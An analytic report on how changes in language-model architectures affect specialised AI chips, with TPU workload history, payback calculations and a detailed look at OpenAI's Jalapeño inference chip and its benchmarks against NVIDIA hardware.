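A hard-wired chip could be paired with a GPU for speculative decoding. The chip would run a small model that drafts tokens almost instantly, and the GPU would run the large model that checks them. When the developer updated the large model, the chip's drafts would become less accurate, but the answers would still come from the new model. This would make a fixed model much less risky to own. AMD hasn't announced such a product, but it would fit the company's plan to pair the technology with GPUs.

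## How frontier architectures change and which changes hardware notices

A chip built for one architecture keeps its value only while developers still use that architecture. How long they do depends partly on what counts as a change. Some changes that matter a lot to AI researchers make no difference to a chip, while others move the bottleneck from one part of the chip to another or require an operation that a fixed circuit can't perform.

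### Google's TPU workloads from 2016 to 2022

The longest public record comes from Google, which does over 90 per cent of its training on TPUs. *TPU v4* (Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues, 2023) lists the share of TPU use that went to each kind of network at four dates.

| Kind of network | July 2016 | April 2019 | February 2020 | October 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation models and simple layered networks | 61% | 27% | 25% | 24% |
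| Recurrent networks | 29% | 21% | 29% | 2% |
| Convolutional networks | 5% | 24% | 18% | 12% |
| Transformers | – | 21% | 28% | 57% |

Recommendation models choose which advertisements or videos to show, and convolutional networks mostly process images. Recurrent networks, once the usual choice for translation, read text one token at a time, updating a running summary at each step.

Transformers went from nothing to more than half of the total in six years, and recurrent networks almost disappeared. The figures aren't fully comparable, because those for 2016 and 2020 cover only inference and those for 2022 only training. A company can keep an old model in service long after it stops training new ones like it, so recurrent networks may well have made up more than 2 per cent of Google's inference in 2022. Still, large language models alone took up 31 per cent of the training two years after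 OpenAI published GPT-3. Jouppi and colleagues point out that designing and deploying a new system takes at least two years.

They conclude that a chip needs a balance between specialisation and flexibility. A lot of effort spent on circuits for recurrent networks would have been of little use by 2022. Design work on the TPU v4 began two years before the GPT-3 paper, so its engineers could hardly have planned for large language models. The chip still trained PaLM, a language model with 540 billion weights, at 57.8 per cent of its peak speed over 50 days. TechInsights' *Google Discloses TPUv4 Details* adds that the next TPU came three years later, after yearly releases of earlier generations, and takes the gap as a sign that the TPU v4 was flexible enough for changing workloads.

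Google did include one specialised block in its TPUs, a set of small processors called SparseCores, which every generation since the second has contained. They look up entries in the very large tables that recommendation models use, a task that matrix units do badly. SparseCores make these models five to seven times as fast and use about 5 per cent of the chip's area and power. If Google had stopped using recommendation models, it would have wasted only that 5 per cent.

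Software also gives designers room to change the circuits. According to a 2021 Google paper (abstract in Semiconductor Engineering's *Evolution of Google's TPUv4i*), a compiler that can translate existing models for a new chip matters more than the chip's ability to run old machine code. A good compiler also helps when models change. One of Google's recommendation models went through 43 versions in five years, about one every six weeks, and ran on all five TPU products of that period. Even Taalas's two-month cycle for making model-specific chips would be too slow to keep up with those versions.

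### Mixture of experts

A typical open language model of 2023, such as Meta's Llama 2, was a stack of nearly identical layers. Each layer ran attention over all earlier tokens and then a feed-forward step that used all of its weights. Developers have since changed both steps.

Mixture-of-experts models replace the feed-forward step with a set of experts, only some of which are used for each token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights but uses 37 billion per token. Training it takes 250 billion operations per token, compared with 2,448 billion for LLaMA-3.1 405B, which uses all its weights every time, according to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025). *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that by 2026 most large mixture-of-experts models shared the same basic design, although they differed in details such as how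 the software balances work between experts. The models are also using a smaller share of their experts for each token. Moonshot's Kimi K2 used 8 of 384 in 2025. Its successor, introduced in Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), has 2.8 trillion weights and uses 16 of 896 experts, according to SemiAnalysis.

Each expert is an ordinary matrix multiplication, so the multipliers need no change. But for a given batch size, the chip uses each weight it fetches fewer times. In a batch of 100 tokens, an older model uses every feed-forward weight 100 times. Kimi K3 sends each token to one in every 56 of its experts, so an average expert receives fewer than two of the 100 tokens. To use each expert's weights 100 times, an operator needs a batch of 5,600 tokens, which usually means spreading the experts over many chips and sending tokens between them.

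The links between chips can then limit the speed. Zhao and colleagues at DeepSeek consider a system in which every chip holds one expert and handles 32 tokens at a time. Each token goes to nine experts and consists of about 7,000 numbers, which take one byte each on the way out and two on the way back. This adds up to 6 megabytes per layer, which takes 121 microseconds to send over a network link of 50 gigabytes a second. The software alternates between two batches, so each layer needs two of these transfers. The model's 61 layers therefore take 14.8 milliseconds, which limits each user to 67 tokens a second. With the 900-gigabyte-a-second links of NVIDIA's 72-GPU systems, the theoretical limit would be about 1,200 tokens a second.

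Faster links stop helping once the chip can send data while it computes. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, each token sent to an expert needs 6hd operations and 3h bytes of communication, where h is the length of the token's list of numbers and d is the width of the expert. The ratio is 2d, or 6,144 operations per byte. A Blackwell GPU can do 5 petaflops in eight bits, so it needs about 810 gigabytes a second of bandwidth to keep its multipliers busy, slightly less than the 900 it has. *DeepSeek-V4* recommends that chipmakers aim for this balance instead of adding bandwidth without limit.

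### Smaller KV caches

Each layer runs attention many times in parallel. Each run, called a head, uses its own set of numbers, called keys and values, for every earlier token, and the KV cache stores them. Older models shrank the cache by having several heads share the same keys and values. Since 2024 DeepSeek has used multi-head latent attention (MLA), which stores one short list of numbers per token in each layer and computes every head's keys and values from it.

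*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model, released in September, that goes further by merging several tokens into one cache entry, reusing the same entries in several layers and storing them in four bits.

| Model | Cache per token | Cache for 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 405B | 516 kilobytes | 66 GB |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 328 kilobytes | 42 GB |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 70 kilobytes | 9 GB |
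| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.89 kilobytes | 0.11 GB |

The figure for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash leaves out a small cache of recent tokens that doesn't grow with the text. Lower precision accounts for a factor of about 3.6 in the 79-fold reduction from DeepSeek-V3, since the other figures are for 16-bit precision. The remaining factor of about 22 comes from the architecture.

A reduction of this size changes which chips make sense. LLaMA-3 70B's cache limits large-batch decode on texts of 4,000 tokens to about 108 operations per byte. DeepSeek-V3 does about half as much arithmetic per token, but its cache is less than a quarter of the size, which raises the limit to about 260. Chips that keep everything in SRAM gain even more. With Llama 3.1 8B, Taalas's HC1 can hold a 16-bit cache of at most about 7,000 tokens, but at 890 bytes per token the same space would hold a million. So although a new architecture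 can make a specialised design obsolete, it can also make one viable if the chip can run the new kind of attention.

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash also does less work in prefill. The last 20 of its 40 layers build their main caches from information produced by the first 20, so most of the input doesn't have to pass through them. The model uses 8 billion weights per token in prefill and 16 billion in decode. A company that had bought prefill chips for an older model would need about half as many for one like this.

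### Sparse attention

Even with a small cache, attention over a million tokens takes a lot of arithmetic if every new token has to consult all of them. Sparse attention consults only some. In DeepSeek-V4, most of this work happens in four steps:

1. The model merges the cache entries of neighbouring tokens into one, using a weighted average.
2. A small scoring network, the indexer, estimates how relevant each merged entry is to the current token.
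3. The software selects the entries with the highest scores.
4. Ordinary attention runs on the selected entries and on the most recent tokens, which the model keeps unmerged.

Other layers of DeepSeek-V4 merge many more tokens into each cache entry and then read all the entries. With a million tokens of text, DeepSeek-V4-Pro does 27 per cent as much arithmetic per token as its predecessor, DeepSeek-V3.2, and needs a cache 10 per cent as large.

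Only the scoring and the final attention are multiplications. The chip must also select the highest scores, and it doesn't know which addresses to read until it has finished. It then must collect short pieces of data scattered across memory, which is slower than reading one long block. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes a way to limit the search. One layer scores every entry and picks 2,048 blocks of eight, and later layers choose their 512 entries from those 16,384. With this method, extending the text from 4,000 tokens to a million increases the arithmetic per new token by only a quarter.

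Merged entries also cause problems for software designed for one entry per token. In speculative decoding, the large model rejects some of the guessed tokens, and the software normally deletes their cache entries. If a rejected token has already been merged with accepted ones, deleting it is not enough. *Adapting Tree-Structured Speculative Decoding to DeepSeek-V4 for Efficient Inference* (2026) therefore modifies the software to track which guesses contributed to each merged entry. This is inconvenient on a GPU and might be impossible on a chip with a fixed cache layout.

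### Linear attention and state-space layers

Some developers have replaced most of the attention layers with linear attention or with state-space layers such as Mamba-2. Instead of a growing cache, both keep a fixed-size table, the state, which they update for every token. Gated DeltaNet, a widely used kind of linear attention, updates the state S by the rule

S_new = αS + β(v − αSk)kᵀ

Here k is a key, which works like an address, and v is the information to store under it. The term αSk is what the faded state would return for that key, so the layer writes only the correction. The number α sets how quickly old information fades, and β sets how large the correction is. Earlier linear attention added vkᵀ for every token, and the entries gradually interfered with one another.

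*What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen3.5 uses three such linear layers for every layer of full attention, which reduces its cache to about a quarter. Removing the linear layers made the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, more than 35,000 times as high, compared with about 82 times for removing the attention layers. The model thus relies mainly on its linear layers. Kimi K3 uses the same three-to-one ratio, according to hfviewer, with its own update rule, Kimi Delta Attention. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) describes models that use even less attention, with mostly Mamba-2 and expert layers and only a few attention layers.

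A fixed-size state suits decode because the work per token no longer depends on the length of the text. Prefill is harder because each update needs the previous state, so a naive program would process the input one token at a time. The software avoids this by processing tokens in chunks, which turns most of the work within each chunk into matrix multiplication. Such programs take time to get right. *What Broke & Why* reports that a training run crashed in the software for Qwen3.5's linear layers, and that speculative decoding brought little benefit.

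The update rule is still changing. *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) trained versions of a hybrid model with 31.6 billion weights that were almost identical except for the recurrent layer, which was Mamba-2, Kimi Delta Attention or the paper's own design. Changing that layer on a GPU means writing new software, but a circuit built for one of the three rules would probably be useless for the others.

### Lookup tables, new connections and diffusion

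Three other changes are less common so far. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash uses a method called Engram, which stores 196 billion weights in lookup tables, in addition to the 552 billion in the rest of the model. The last two to four tokens determine which entries the model needs, so the software can fetch them from the server's ordinary memory before the chip reaches the layer that uses them. The lookups require hardly any arithmetic, but the chip must be able to receive outside data in the middle of the network.

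Developers have also changed the connections between layers. In older transformers, each layer adds its output to a single running list of numbers. DeepSeek-V4 keeps several such lists and mixes them at every layer. Kimi K3's Attention Residuals apply attention across the model's depth (SemiAnalysis, *Kimi K3*, 2026). Both methods need little arithmetic but require moving more activations.

Instead of writing one token at a time, diffusion language models start with a block of blank or random tokens and improve the whole block over several rounds. Inception Labs has offered such models under the name Mercury since 2025, and Google showed an experimental one, Gemini Diffusion, the same year. If a model writes 32 tokens in eight rounds, the chip reads the weights eight times instead of 32, but it does eight times as much arithmetic because it processes all 32 tokens in each round. Decode then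 looks much more like prefill, and extra multipliers become useful again. None of the large open models described above works this way. If diffusion became common, chips designed for ordinary decode, with high bandwidth and few multipliers, would be badly matched to it.

### Which changes a chip can absorb

The next table compares a programmable chip with matrix units to a hypothetical chip that can run only the layers of a 2023 transformer.

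| Change | What it alters | Programmable chip with matrix units | Chip fixed to a 2023 transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | Fewer uses of each fetched weight, more memory, more traffic between chips | Absorbs it, given enough memory and fast links | Multipliers still useful, but no way to route tokens |
| Compressed KV cache | Less memory traffic, slightly more arithmetic | Absorbs it | Works only if the attention circuits accept the new steps |
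| Cache shared between layers | Less memory | Absorbs it | Works only if layers can read each other's caches |
| Sparse attention | Selection of entries, scattered reads | Absorbs it, with the selection on slower general circuits | Breaks |
| Linear attention and state-space layers | Fixed-size state, new update rule | Absorbs it once the software exists | Breaks |
| Lookup tables | Reads from outside memory, little arithmetic | Absorbs it | Breaks |
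| New connections between layers | More movement of activations | Absorbs it, with some loss of speed | Breaks if the data path is fixed |
| Diffusion | More arithmetic per byte, several rounds per block | Absorbs it | Multipliers still useful, but not the control circuits |

None of these changes stops a matrix engine from working, although several slow it down until programmers adapt their software. A real architecture-specific chip would be less rigid than the one in the last column. Etched, for example, meant its transformer chip to accept custom layers. But every extra layer type a chip supports brings back some of the control circuits the designer wanted to remove. By Dally's figures, removing all of those circuits saves only about 20 per cent of the energy, so a designer gives up little by keeping them.

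### How stable the transformer is

Frontier architectures have been stable in several ways. Researchers introduced the transformer in 2017, and nearly all leading language models whose designs are public still descend from it. Matrix multiplication has lasted longer, since all four kinds of network in Google's table rely on it. DeepSeek also kept its basic design for expert layers from DeepSeek-V2 through to DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and NVIDIA used the same architecture for Nemotron 3 Super and Nemotron 3 Ultra, which is more than four times the size.

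Attention has been much less stable. Between December 2024 and September 2026 DeepSeek released models with four different designs:

- DeepSeek-V3 compressed the cache but read all of it.
- DeepSeek-V3.2 added the selection of tokens.
- DeepSeek-V4 merged tokens, with two kinds of layer that merged them to different degrees.
- DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash dropped the kind that merged most heavily and shared caches between layers.

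A circuit for DeepSeek-V4's heavily merged attention would have been out of date within months, even for a customer who used only DeepSeek's models. Moonshot made a larger change in about a year, from full attention in every layer of Kimi K2 to linear attention in three-quarters of the layers of Kimi K3. NVIDIA also changed the feed-forward step in its models. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) replaced the previous generation's ordinary feed-forward layers with experts, and Nemotron 3 Super then replaced these experts with a different kind.

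Developers show some signs of agreement on the ratio of linear to full attention. Three teams independently arrived at three to one, according to *What Broke & Why*. The choice may not be critical, since *Does the Mixer Matter?* (2026) notes that one to one did almost as well in Moonshot's own tests. Developers disagree on more basic matters. DeepSeek uses sparse attention almost throughout, Moonshot and Alibaba mix full attention with two different kinds of linear attention, and NVIDIA relies on Mamba-2. On this evidence, open models have become less alike since 2023, when a chip designer could have assumed that they would all use much the same attention.

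Both descriptions are accurate, but they have different consequences for hardware. The stable part is matrix multiplication in the feed-forward or expert layers, which GPUs and TPUs already do efficiently. An architecture-specific chip would have to gain most of its advantage from the rest of the layer, whose design changes almost every generation.

### The hardware lottery

Chips also influence which architectures succeed. Hooker (2020) uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. She warns that specialised chips make it increasingly costly to pursue other ideas.

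Transformers replaced recurrent networks at least partly because they suited the hardware better. During training, a recurrent network has to process one token before it can start the next, which leaves most of a large matrix unit idle. A transformer processes all the tokens at once, which, as Jouppi and colleagues note, lets it learn from much larger data sets. Recurrent networks might have lasted longer on machines that were good at long chains of small steps. Similarly, Mamba-2, a descendant of recurrent networks, became practical for large models after Tri Dao and Albert Gu rewrote its main calculation in 2024 so that most of it was matrix multiplication.

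If the available chips influence research this strongly, specialisation could slow the architecture changes that threaten specialised chips. Suppose most of the world's AI chips ran only transformers. A rival architecture would have to be good enough that people would run it on the few chips that supported it, or build new ones. Etched was relying on this effect when it hoped that cheap transformers would keep rival architectures from replacing them.

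Developers design models to suit the chips they have. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 for China with slower links between chips, and limited how many servers the model could send each token to. It removed that limit in DeepSeek-V4, which hides the delays by communicating and computing at the same time. For DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the company slightly changed the mixing between layers so that each step uses numbers from the previous layer. The chip can then do the whole step in one pass, which halves the memory traffic compared with the original software. DeepSeek also used MXFP4 in the indexer because more chips support it, although other four-bit formats were more accurate.

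NVIDIA has done the same with its expert layers. In *LatentMoE*, Elango, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) looked for the design that gives the most accuracy per operation and per weight. Their design shortens each token's list of numbers before sending it to the experts, which reduces the traffic about fourfold, and NVIDIA uses it in Nemotron 3 Super and Ultra. Google's engineers have searched for combinations of model settings and network layout that suit the TPU v4, and Jouppi and colleagues give examples of gains between 1.2 and 2.3 times. Model developers also try to influence chip design. *DeepSeek-V4*, for example, includes requests to chipmakers. One concerns the model's experts, which multiply four-bit weights by eight-bit activations. Current chips do this no faster than they multiply eight-bit numbers together, but DeepSeek estimates that future chips could do it a third more efficiently.

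All this is good evidence for Hooker's general point, but it does little to support the case for a transformer-only chip. Developers adapted their models to GPUs, TPUs and Huawei's processors, which are all programmable. Architectures run well on such chips if they consist mainly of matrix multiplication and use memory and communication sparingly, whatever kind of attention they have. The KV cache puts so much strain on memory that developers have reason to change the attention mechanism, and most of DeepSeek's and Moonshot's changes reduce that strain. Developers would have the same reason to change it on a transformer-only chip with the same memory, but the chip couldn't run many of their solutions.

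Developers sometimes adopt designs that suit existing hardware poorly. Expert layers and sparse attention both involve irregular work that matrix units do badly, but they saved so much arithmetic and memory that developers used them anyway. An architecture-specific chip could hold back change only if it were so common that developers couldn't ignore it, and none is close to being that common.

In Semiconductor Engineering's *When To Expect Domain-Specific AI Chips*, from 2024, Elad Alon of the chip design company Blue Cheetah says that the more a designer builds into a chip, the greater the risk of missing the next wave. He adds that fully general-purpose systems can hardly meet the demand for computing within the available power. Surrounding matrix units with programmable circuits is a compromise between specialised and general-purpose designs, and no change in architecture has yet made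 it a poor choice.

### What closed models leave unknown

Nearly all of this evidence comes from open models. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size and architecture from its 2023 report on the model, and the developers of the strongest closed models have published little about their designs since. Google has said its Gemini models are mixture-of-experts transformers. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss is also a mixture-of-experts model, and half of its attention layers attend only to recent tokens, but it may differ greatly from the company's best models. It isn't publicly known how much the strongest closed models use linear attention, sparse attention or compressed caches, or how often their designs change.

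Open models may give a distorted picture of how frontier architectures change. Many come from Chinese companies that have limited access to the best chips, and so have more reason to redesign attention to save memory. American developers with more hardware may be able to keep a simpler design for longer, but they also spend far more on research and may have changed their designs more than outsiders realise. Claude runs on three different programmable chip designs, so its architecture presumably consists mainly of matrix multiplication and doesn't depend on a circuit that only one of them has.

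Secrecy matters most to independent chipmakers. Google's chip designers can ask their colleagues what the next Gemini will need. A start-up has to either persuade a leading developer to share its plans several years ahead or rely on published models, which may not resemble those of the largest chip buyers.

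## Design time, development cost and payback

A start-up that has to guess at other companies' models takes a smaller risk if it can get a chip into service quickly and cheaply. Design time, development cost and the pace of architecture change should therefore be considered together. Together they favour programmable inference chips made in large numbers, such as OpenAI's Jalapeño, the best-documented recent design.

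### From specification to deployment

*Behind OpenAI's 9-Month Chip* (2026), a sceptical blog post, describes the usual stages of chip design. Architects decide what the chip should do and how fast. Engineers then write code that describes its logic circuits and check that the logic is correct, which often takes more than half of the schedule. In physical design, they place the transistors and route the wires between them. At tape-out, they send the finished layout to the manufacturer.

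Shilov (2026), in *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor*, puts the usual design time at one and a half to two years. HotHardware's *OpenAI And Broadcom Reveal Jalapeño AI Chip* gives two to three years from concept to tape-out for a chip on a leading manufacturing process. According to TechNode (2025), the manufacturer needs about six months after tape-out to produce finished chips, which may not work. If they don't, the engineers have to find the fault and tape out again.

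Working chips still need testing in servers, and production takes time to build up. *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026) gives enough dates to follow one chip through all the stages.

| Stage | Usual time | Jalapeño |
|---|---|---|
| Concept to tape-out | 1.5–3 years | 9–19 months, depending on where the count starts |
| Tape-out to finished chips | About 6 months | About 6 months, to May 2026 |
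| Finished chips to first deployment | – | About 7 months, if OpenAI meets its target of the end of 2026 |
| First deployment to most of the output | – | About a year, to late 2027 |

The stages after tape-out will take about two years, longer than the design did.

Tape-out alone typically costs tens of millions of dollars. Industry sources cited in Business Day's *OpenAI plans to cut Nvidia dependency with own AI chip* (2025) put the whole project for one version of an ambitious chip at $500 million, and said software and peripherals could double that. Smaller projects on older manufacturing processes can cost much less, such as Taalas's, which cost $30 million.

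Service life is harder to estimate, because a chip can become uneconomic long before it breaks. Four years is a reasonable working figure. Some chips will stay in use longer, since business customers often build their software around one AI model and want it to stay available. TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño* argues that such long-lived models need long-lived hardware.

### The payback condition

A specialised chip repays its development cost if

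units made × saving per unit per year × expected useful years > development cost

Suppose a GPU costs $40,000, including its share of the server, and works for four years, which comes to $10,000 a year. A new chip designed for one phase of inference does the same work for $28,000, saving $3,000 a year. This 30 per cent saving is about the middle of the range that *SPAD* estimated for separate prefill and decode chips. If power and buildings cost the same for both chips and development costs $1 billion, the company has to make about 83,000 chips to recover the development cost.

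A large AI developer can use that many. By Shan and colleagues' figures, a Jalapeño system with 128 chips draws about 160 kilowatts, or 1.25 kilowatts per chip. OpenAI's next goal of 100 megawatts would therefore take 80,000 chips, and a gigawatt would take 800,000. In October 2025, OpenAI and Broadcom announced a partnership with plans for ten gigawatts by the end of 2029, Tom's Hardware reported. At one gigawatt, a development cost of $1 billion is only $1,250 per chip. The larger risk for such a buyer is that the chip arrives too late or goes out of use too early.

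Delay matters because GPUs improve while engineers design the new chip. At 36 per cent a year, the trend at constant precision, a three-year project reduces the chip's advantage by a factor of about 2.5 (1.36³), and a nine-month project by a factor of 1.26. To offer a 30 per cent saving at launch, the chip must do 1.43 times as much work per dollar as the GPUs then on sale. That means beating the GPUs on sale at the start of the project by a factor of 3.6 if it takes three years, or 1.8 if it takes nine months. This overstates the difficulty somewhat, because the new chip can also use the latest manufacturing process and memory, which account for part of the trend.

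Later GPUs don't reduce the saving on specialised chips already in service, since the owner would otherwise have bought GPUs at the same time and kept them just as long. But they limit how long it makes sense to keep producing the specialised chips. If GPUs improve by 36 per cent a year, new ones would catch up with a 1.43-fold lead in about 14 months.

Architecture change can also end a chip's use early. If this happens at a constant rate h per year, and the chip would otherwise last L years, then

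expected useful years = (1 − e^(−hL)) / h

If architectures are replaced at a rate of 30 per cent a year, a chip's expected useful life falls from four years to 2.3. The architecture it was designed for must also last until launch, which has a 41 per cent chance if development takes three years and an 80 per cent chance if it takes nine months.

Nobody has measured this rate, and it depends on how closely the circuits are tied to a particular model design. DeepSeek used four attention designs in 21 months, so 30 per cent may be too low for a circuit that can run only one of them. It is far too high for a chip designed around little more than matrix multiplication.

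### Three chips compared

The payback condition is too easy to meet for chips that may go out of use early, because it leaves out the remaining value that the owner would lose. A stricter version subtracts each chip's full price from the value of the GPU work it replaces over its expected life. The next table applies this version from the day the chips enter service.

| | Phase-specific | Architecture-specific | Model-specific |
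|---|---|---|---|
| Price of chips that replace one $40,000 GPU | $28,000 | $28,000 | $4,000 |
| Yearly rate at which the chip goes out of use | 5% | 30% | 100% |
| Expected useful years | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| Value of the GPU work replaced | $36,300 | $23,300 | $9,800 |
| Gain before development cost | $8,300 | −$4,700 | $5,800 |
| Development cost | $1 billion | $1 billion | $20 million per model |
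| GPUs to replace before the project pays | 121,000 | Never | 3,400 |

The prices and rates are illustrative, but the pattern doesn't depend much on them. An architecture-specific chip has to do at least 1.7 times as much work per dollar as a GPU to make up for its shorter life. A chip that is 30 per cent cheaper than a GPU doesn't reach that level, so it loses money on every unit, and neither higher volume nor cheaper development would make it profitable. With a twofold advantage, the company would need to replace about 300,000 GPUs to recover the development cost, and with a fivefold advantage about 65,000. The case for such a chip therefore depends on how much is gained by fixing the architecture, and the small saving from removing instructions isn't enough.

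The model-specific chip needs a much larger advantage. A rate of 100 per cent means the developer replaces the model after a year on average. At a quarter of the GPU's price, the chips would lose money at any volume. The table assumes a tenth, which is half the advantage Taalas claims. It also assumes that adapting the chip to each new model costs only $20 million, because most of the design stays the same. It leaves out the cost of the underlying platform.

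On those assumptions, a model-specific chip can pay off in small numbers. A two-month turnaround helps because it leaves an 85 per cent chance that the model will still be in use when the chips arrive. But this holds only for small models. If masks for a trillion-weight model cost $450 million, the upper estimate, the company would have to replace about 77,000 GPUs within a year or so to break even, even if the chips stayed equally cheap. For a speech recogniser that stays in service for three years on average, it would need to replace only about 1,100.

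### What OpenAI designed

Jalapeño is OpenAI's first chip. Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, told Lorica (2026) in *Inside OpenAI's First Chip* that the project began with a decision by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman to lower the cost of inference. The plan seems to have changed, because in February 2025 TechNode, citing Reuters, described the coming chip as focused on training, and the finished chip isn't designed for training. *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (Axios, 2026) notes that this leaves OpenAI highly dependent on NVIDIA and other suppliers.

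OpenAI designed the architecture, Broadcom turned it into a physical layout, and TSMC manufactures the chip on a 3-nanometre process. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* lists 216 gigabytes of HBM4, a newer generation of high-bandwidth memory, running at 15.4 terabytes a second. The chip's peak speed is 13.4 petaflops in MXFP4. That is about 870 operations for each byte read from memory, compared with about 1,600 for NVIDIA's Rubin, so the chip has more memory bandwidth relative to its computing speed, as decode requires.

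The multipliers form systolic arrays, like those in Google's TPU, but they can also work efficiently on small matrices. The chip has 64 slices, each close to its own section of the HBM. If the software places weights and KV caches in the right slices, most data travels only a short distance. On a GPU, every memory access goes through a complicated shared system, and the delays are tolerable only when the GPU has enough other work to do while it waits.

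These delays matter most for a single user. Jalapeño produces 700 tokens a second for one user of DeepSeek R1, which uses about 37 billion weights per token. Reading those weights in MXFP4 at that speed requires about 14 terabytes a second of memory bandwidth. One chip can deliver more than that, and the whole model needs at least two chips. Memory bandwidth therefore isn't the limit, and cutting delays further would still help.

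### How much flexibility OpenAI kept

OpenAI knows its own plans better than any outside chipmaker could, but it didn't tie its Jalapeño chip to one model architecture. The chip has general-purpose scalar and vector circuits beside its matrix units, and engineers even ran the video game *Doom* on it. Shan and colleagues call it a general inference chip and reject the common description of it as a chip for OpenAI's own models.

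OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports that three open models outside the original production plan reached high performance on the chip within two months. One was DeepSeek R1, which uses compressed attention, something OpenAI had never programmed for the chip. Codex, the company's coding agent, wrote the necessary code.

OpenAI also chose not to build separate chips for prefill and decode, because the right mix of the two is hard to predict. The balance of new input, cached input and output has shifted as models moved from answering questions to long reasoning and then to agent work, and it varies during the day. Shan and colleagues add that splitting the phases can still be the better choice when demand is large, stable and predictable, and that NVIDIA's and AMD's GPUs benefit from it considerably.

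The network is flexible for a similar reason. It can join up to 2,048 chips, far more than today's models need, so the system could run models with 10 or 20 trillion weights, or with contexts of several million tokens. The network accounts for only about 10 per cent of the system's cost, a modest price for this flexibility.

OpenAI gave up flexibility mainly in precision. Jalapeño runs four times as fast in MXFP4 as in MXFP8, while most chips only double their speed when they go from eight bits to four. A model that needed eight-bit multiplication throughout would lose three-quarters of the peak speed. OpenAI has evidently bet that four-bit inference will last, which looks safer than betting on any particular kind of attention.

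### Results against Blackwell and Rubin

OpenAI compared Jalapeño with NVIDIA's Blackwell systems on three open models, using inputs of about 8,000 tokens and outputs of about 1,000. None of the systems used speculative decoding. OpenAI divided throughput by each chip's rated power, which is 700 watts for Jalapeño, 1,200 for the GB200 and 1,400 for the GB300. Multiplying the results by those ratings gives throughput per chip.

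| Model | NVIDIA chip | Peak throughput per watt | Peak throughput per chip | Fastest output for one user (tokens a second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | GB200 | 1.9× | 1.1× | 1,459 against 535 |
| DeepSeek R1 | GB300 | 1.7× | 0.8× | 700 against 169 |
| Kimi K2.5 | GB300 | 1.5× | 0.8× | 694 against 182 |

At peak throughput, Jalapeño does about as much work as a Blackwell GPU, or somewhat less, but uses much less power. That suits OpenAI, which is short of electricity for its data centres rather than money. The chip's clearest advantage is its speed for individual users. OpenAI also reports 54 to 104 times as much throughput per watt when both systems must match NVIDIA's fastest output for one user, but such ratios are always huge when one system is near its limit.

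Rated chip power leaves out the electricity used by the rest of the system. Shan and colleagues counted all the electricity and still found Jalapeño ahead of Blackwell in almost every setting. They watched some of the runs in OpenAI's laboratory, but OpenAI supplied all the figures. They didn't see results for long agent sessions, which put more strain on cache management, or for the newest open models.

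They also think Jalapeño should be compared with Rubin rather than Blackwell, since Rubin uses the same generation of memory and was already starting to reach customers in August 2026. Compared with early Rubin results, Jalapeño produced more tokens per megawatt and about as many per dollar. Rubin used speculative decoding in that comparison and Jalapeño didn't, so Jalapeño may have more room to improve. Part of the cost saving comes from paying Broadcom's profit margin, which is lower than NVIDIA's.

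This is a very good result for a first chip, because first-generation AI chips are usually uncompetitive. Jalapeño's lead could still shrink before most of the chips are made. Rahman estimates that the energy efficiency of leading AI chips has been improving by about 40 per cent a year. At that rate it roughly doubles in the two years between the chip's tape-out and the bulk of its production, a gain slightly larger than Jalapeño's lead over Blackwell in peak throughput per watt. Meanwhile, OpenAI has a revised version in manufacture that should be about 25 per cent more efficient, and a second generation is well into development.

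### The nine-month design

In its June announcement, OpenAI (2026) said that Jalapeño went from initial design to tape-out in nine months, which it believed was the fastest development of any chip of its class. Other accounts give 16 or 19 months, probably because they start counting earlier. Shan and colleagues count 16 months from the first hiring in mid-2024 to tape-out in November 2025. OpenAI and Broadcom had already worked together for more than 18 months by October 2025, which would explain the 19-month figure.

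*Behind OpenAI's 9-Month Chip* suggests that the nine months began only once the logic was final. This contradicts OpenAI's wording, but outsiders cannot check when "initial design" began. Roach (2026), in *‘This is how AI should be used’*, reports that OpenAI halved the typical development time, which is consistent with nine months if the typical time is the low end of Shilov's range.

The choice between nine and 16 months matters less to the payback calculation than it seems. GPUs improve by a factor of 1.26 in nine months and 1.5 in 16 months. They improve by a factor of nearly three over the full period from the first hiring to the bulk of production, which is about three and a half years.

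How much AI contributed to the short schedule is uncertain. OpenAI says that its models explored alternative designs and shortened the cycles of measurement and verification. They also improved the arithmetic circuits, reducing the area of the matrix engine by 10 per cent and of the vector units by 8 per cent. The same blog post quotes Brockman as saying that the models started from components engineers had already optimised, and that the models saved weeks but human designers could have found the same improvements. He said that one improvement was about twentieth on the engineers' list and would have taken them at least another month to reach.

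Broadcom's experience probably saved more time than this. The company had already built custom chips for Google and others, so it could reuse tested circuits and an established route to manufacture. Shan and colleagues take the schedule as evidence that AI speeds up chip design, but they also credit heavy spending, pragmatic decisions and a strong team. We can't tell from one project how much each of these contributed.

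### Whether AI will shorten chip design further

Evidence from other companies points the same way but mostly concerns single tasks. At NVIDIA's GTC conference in 2026, Bill Dally described NVCell, a tool that adapts the company's standard cell library to a new manufacturing process. Standard cells are small ready-made circuits that designers combine into larger ones. Adapting the library used to take eight people about ten months. NVCell does it overnight on one GPU, with results that match or beat the human designs. The time saved is large, but a company has to do this task only once for each new process.

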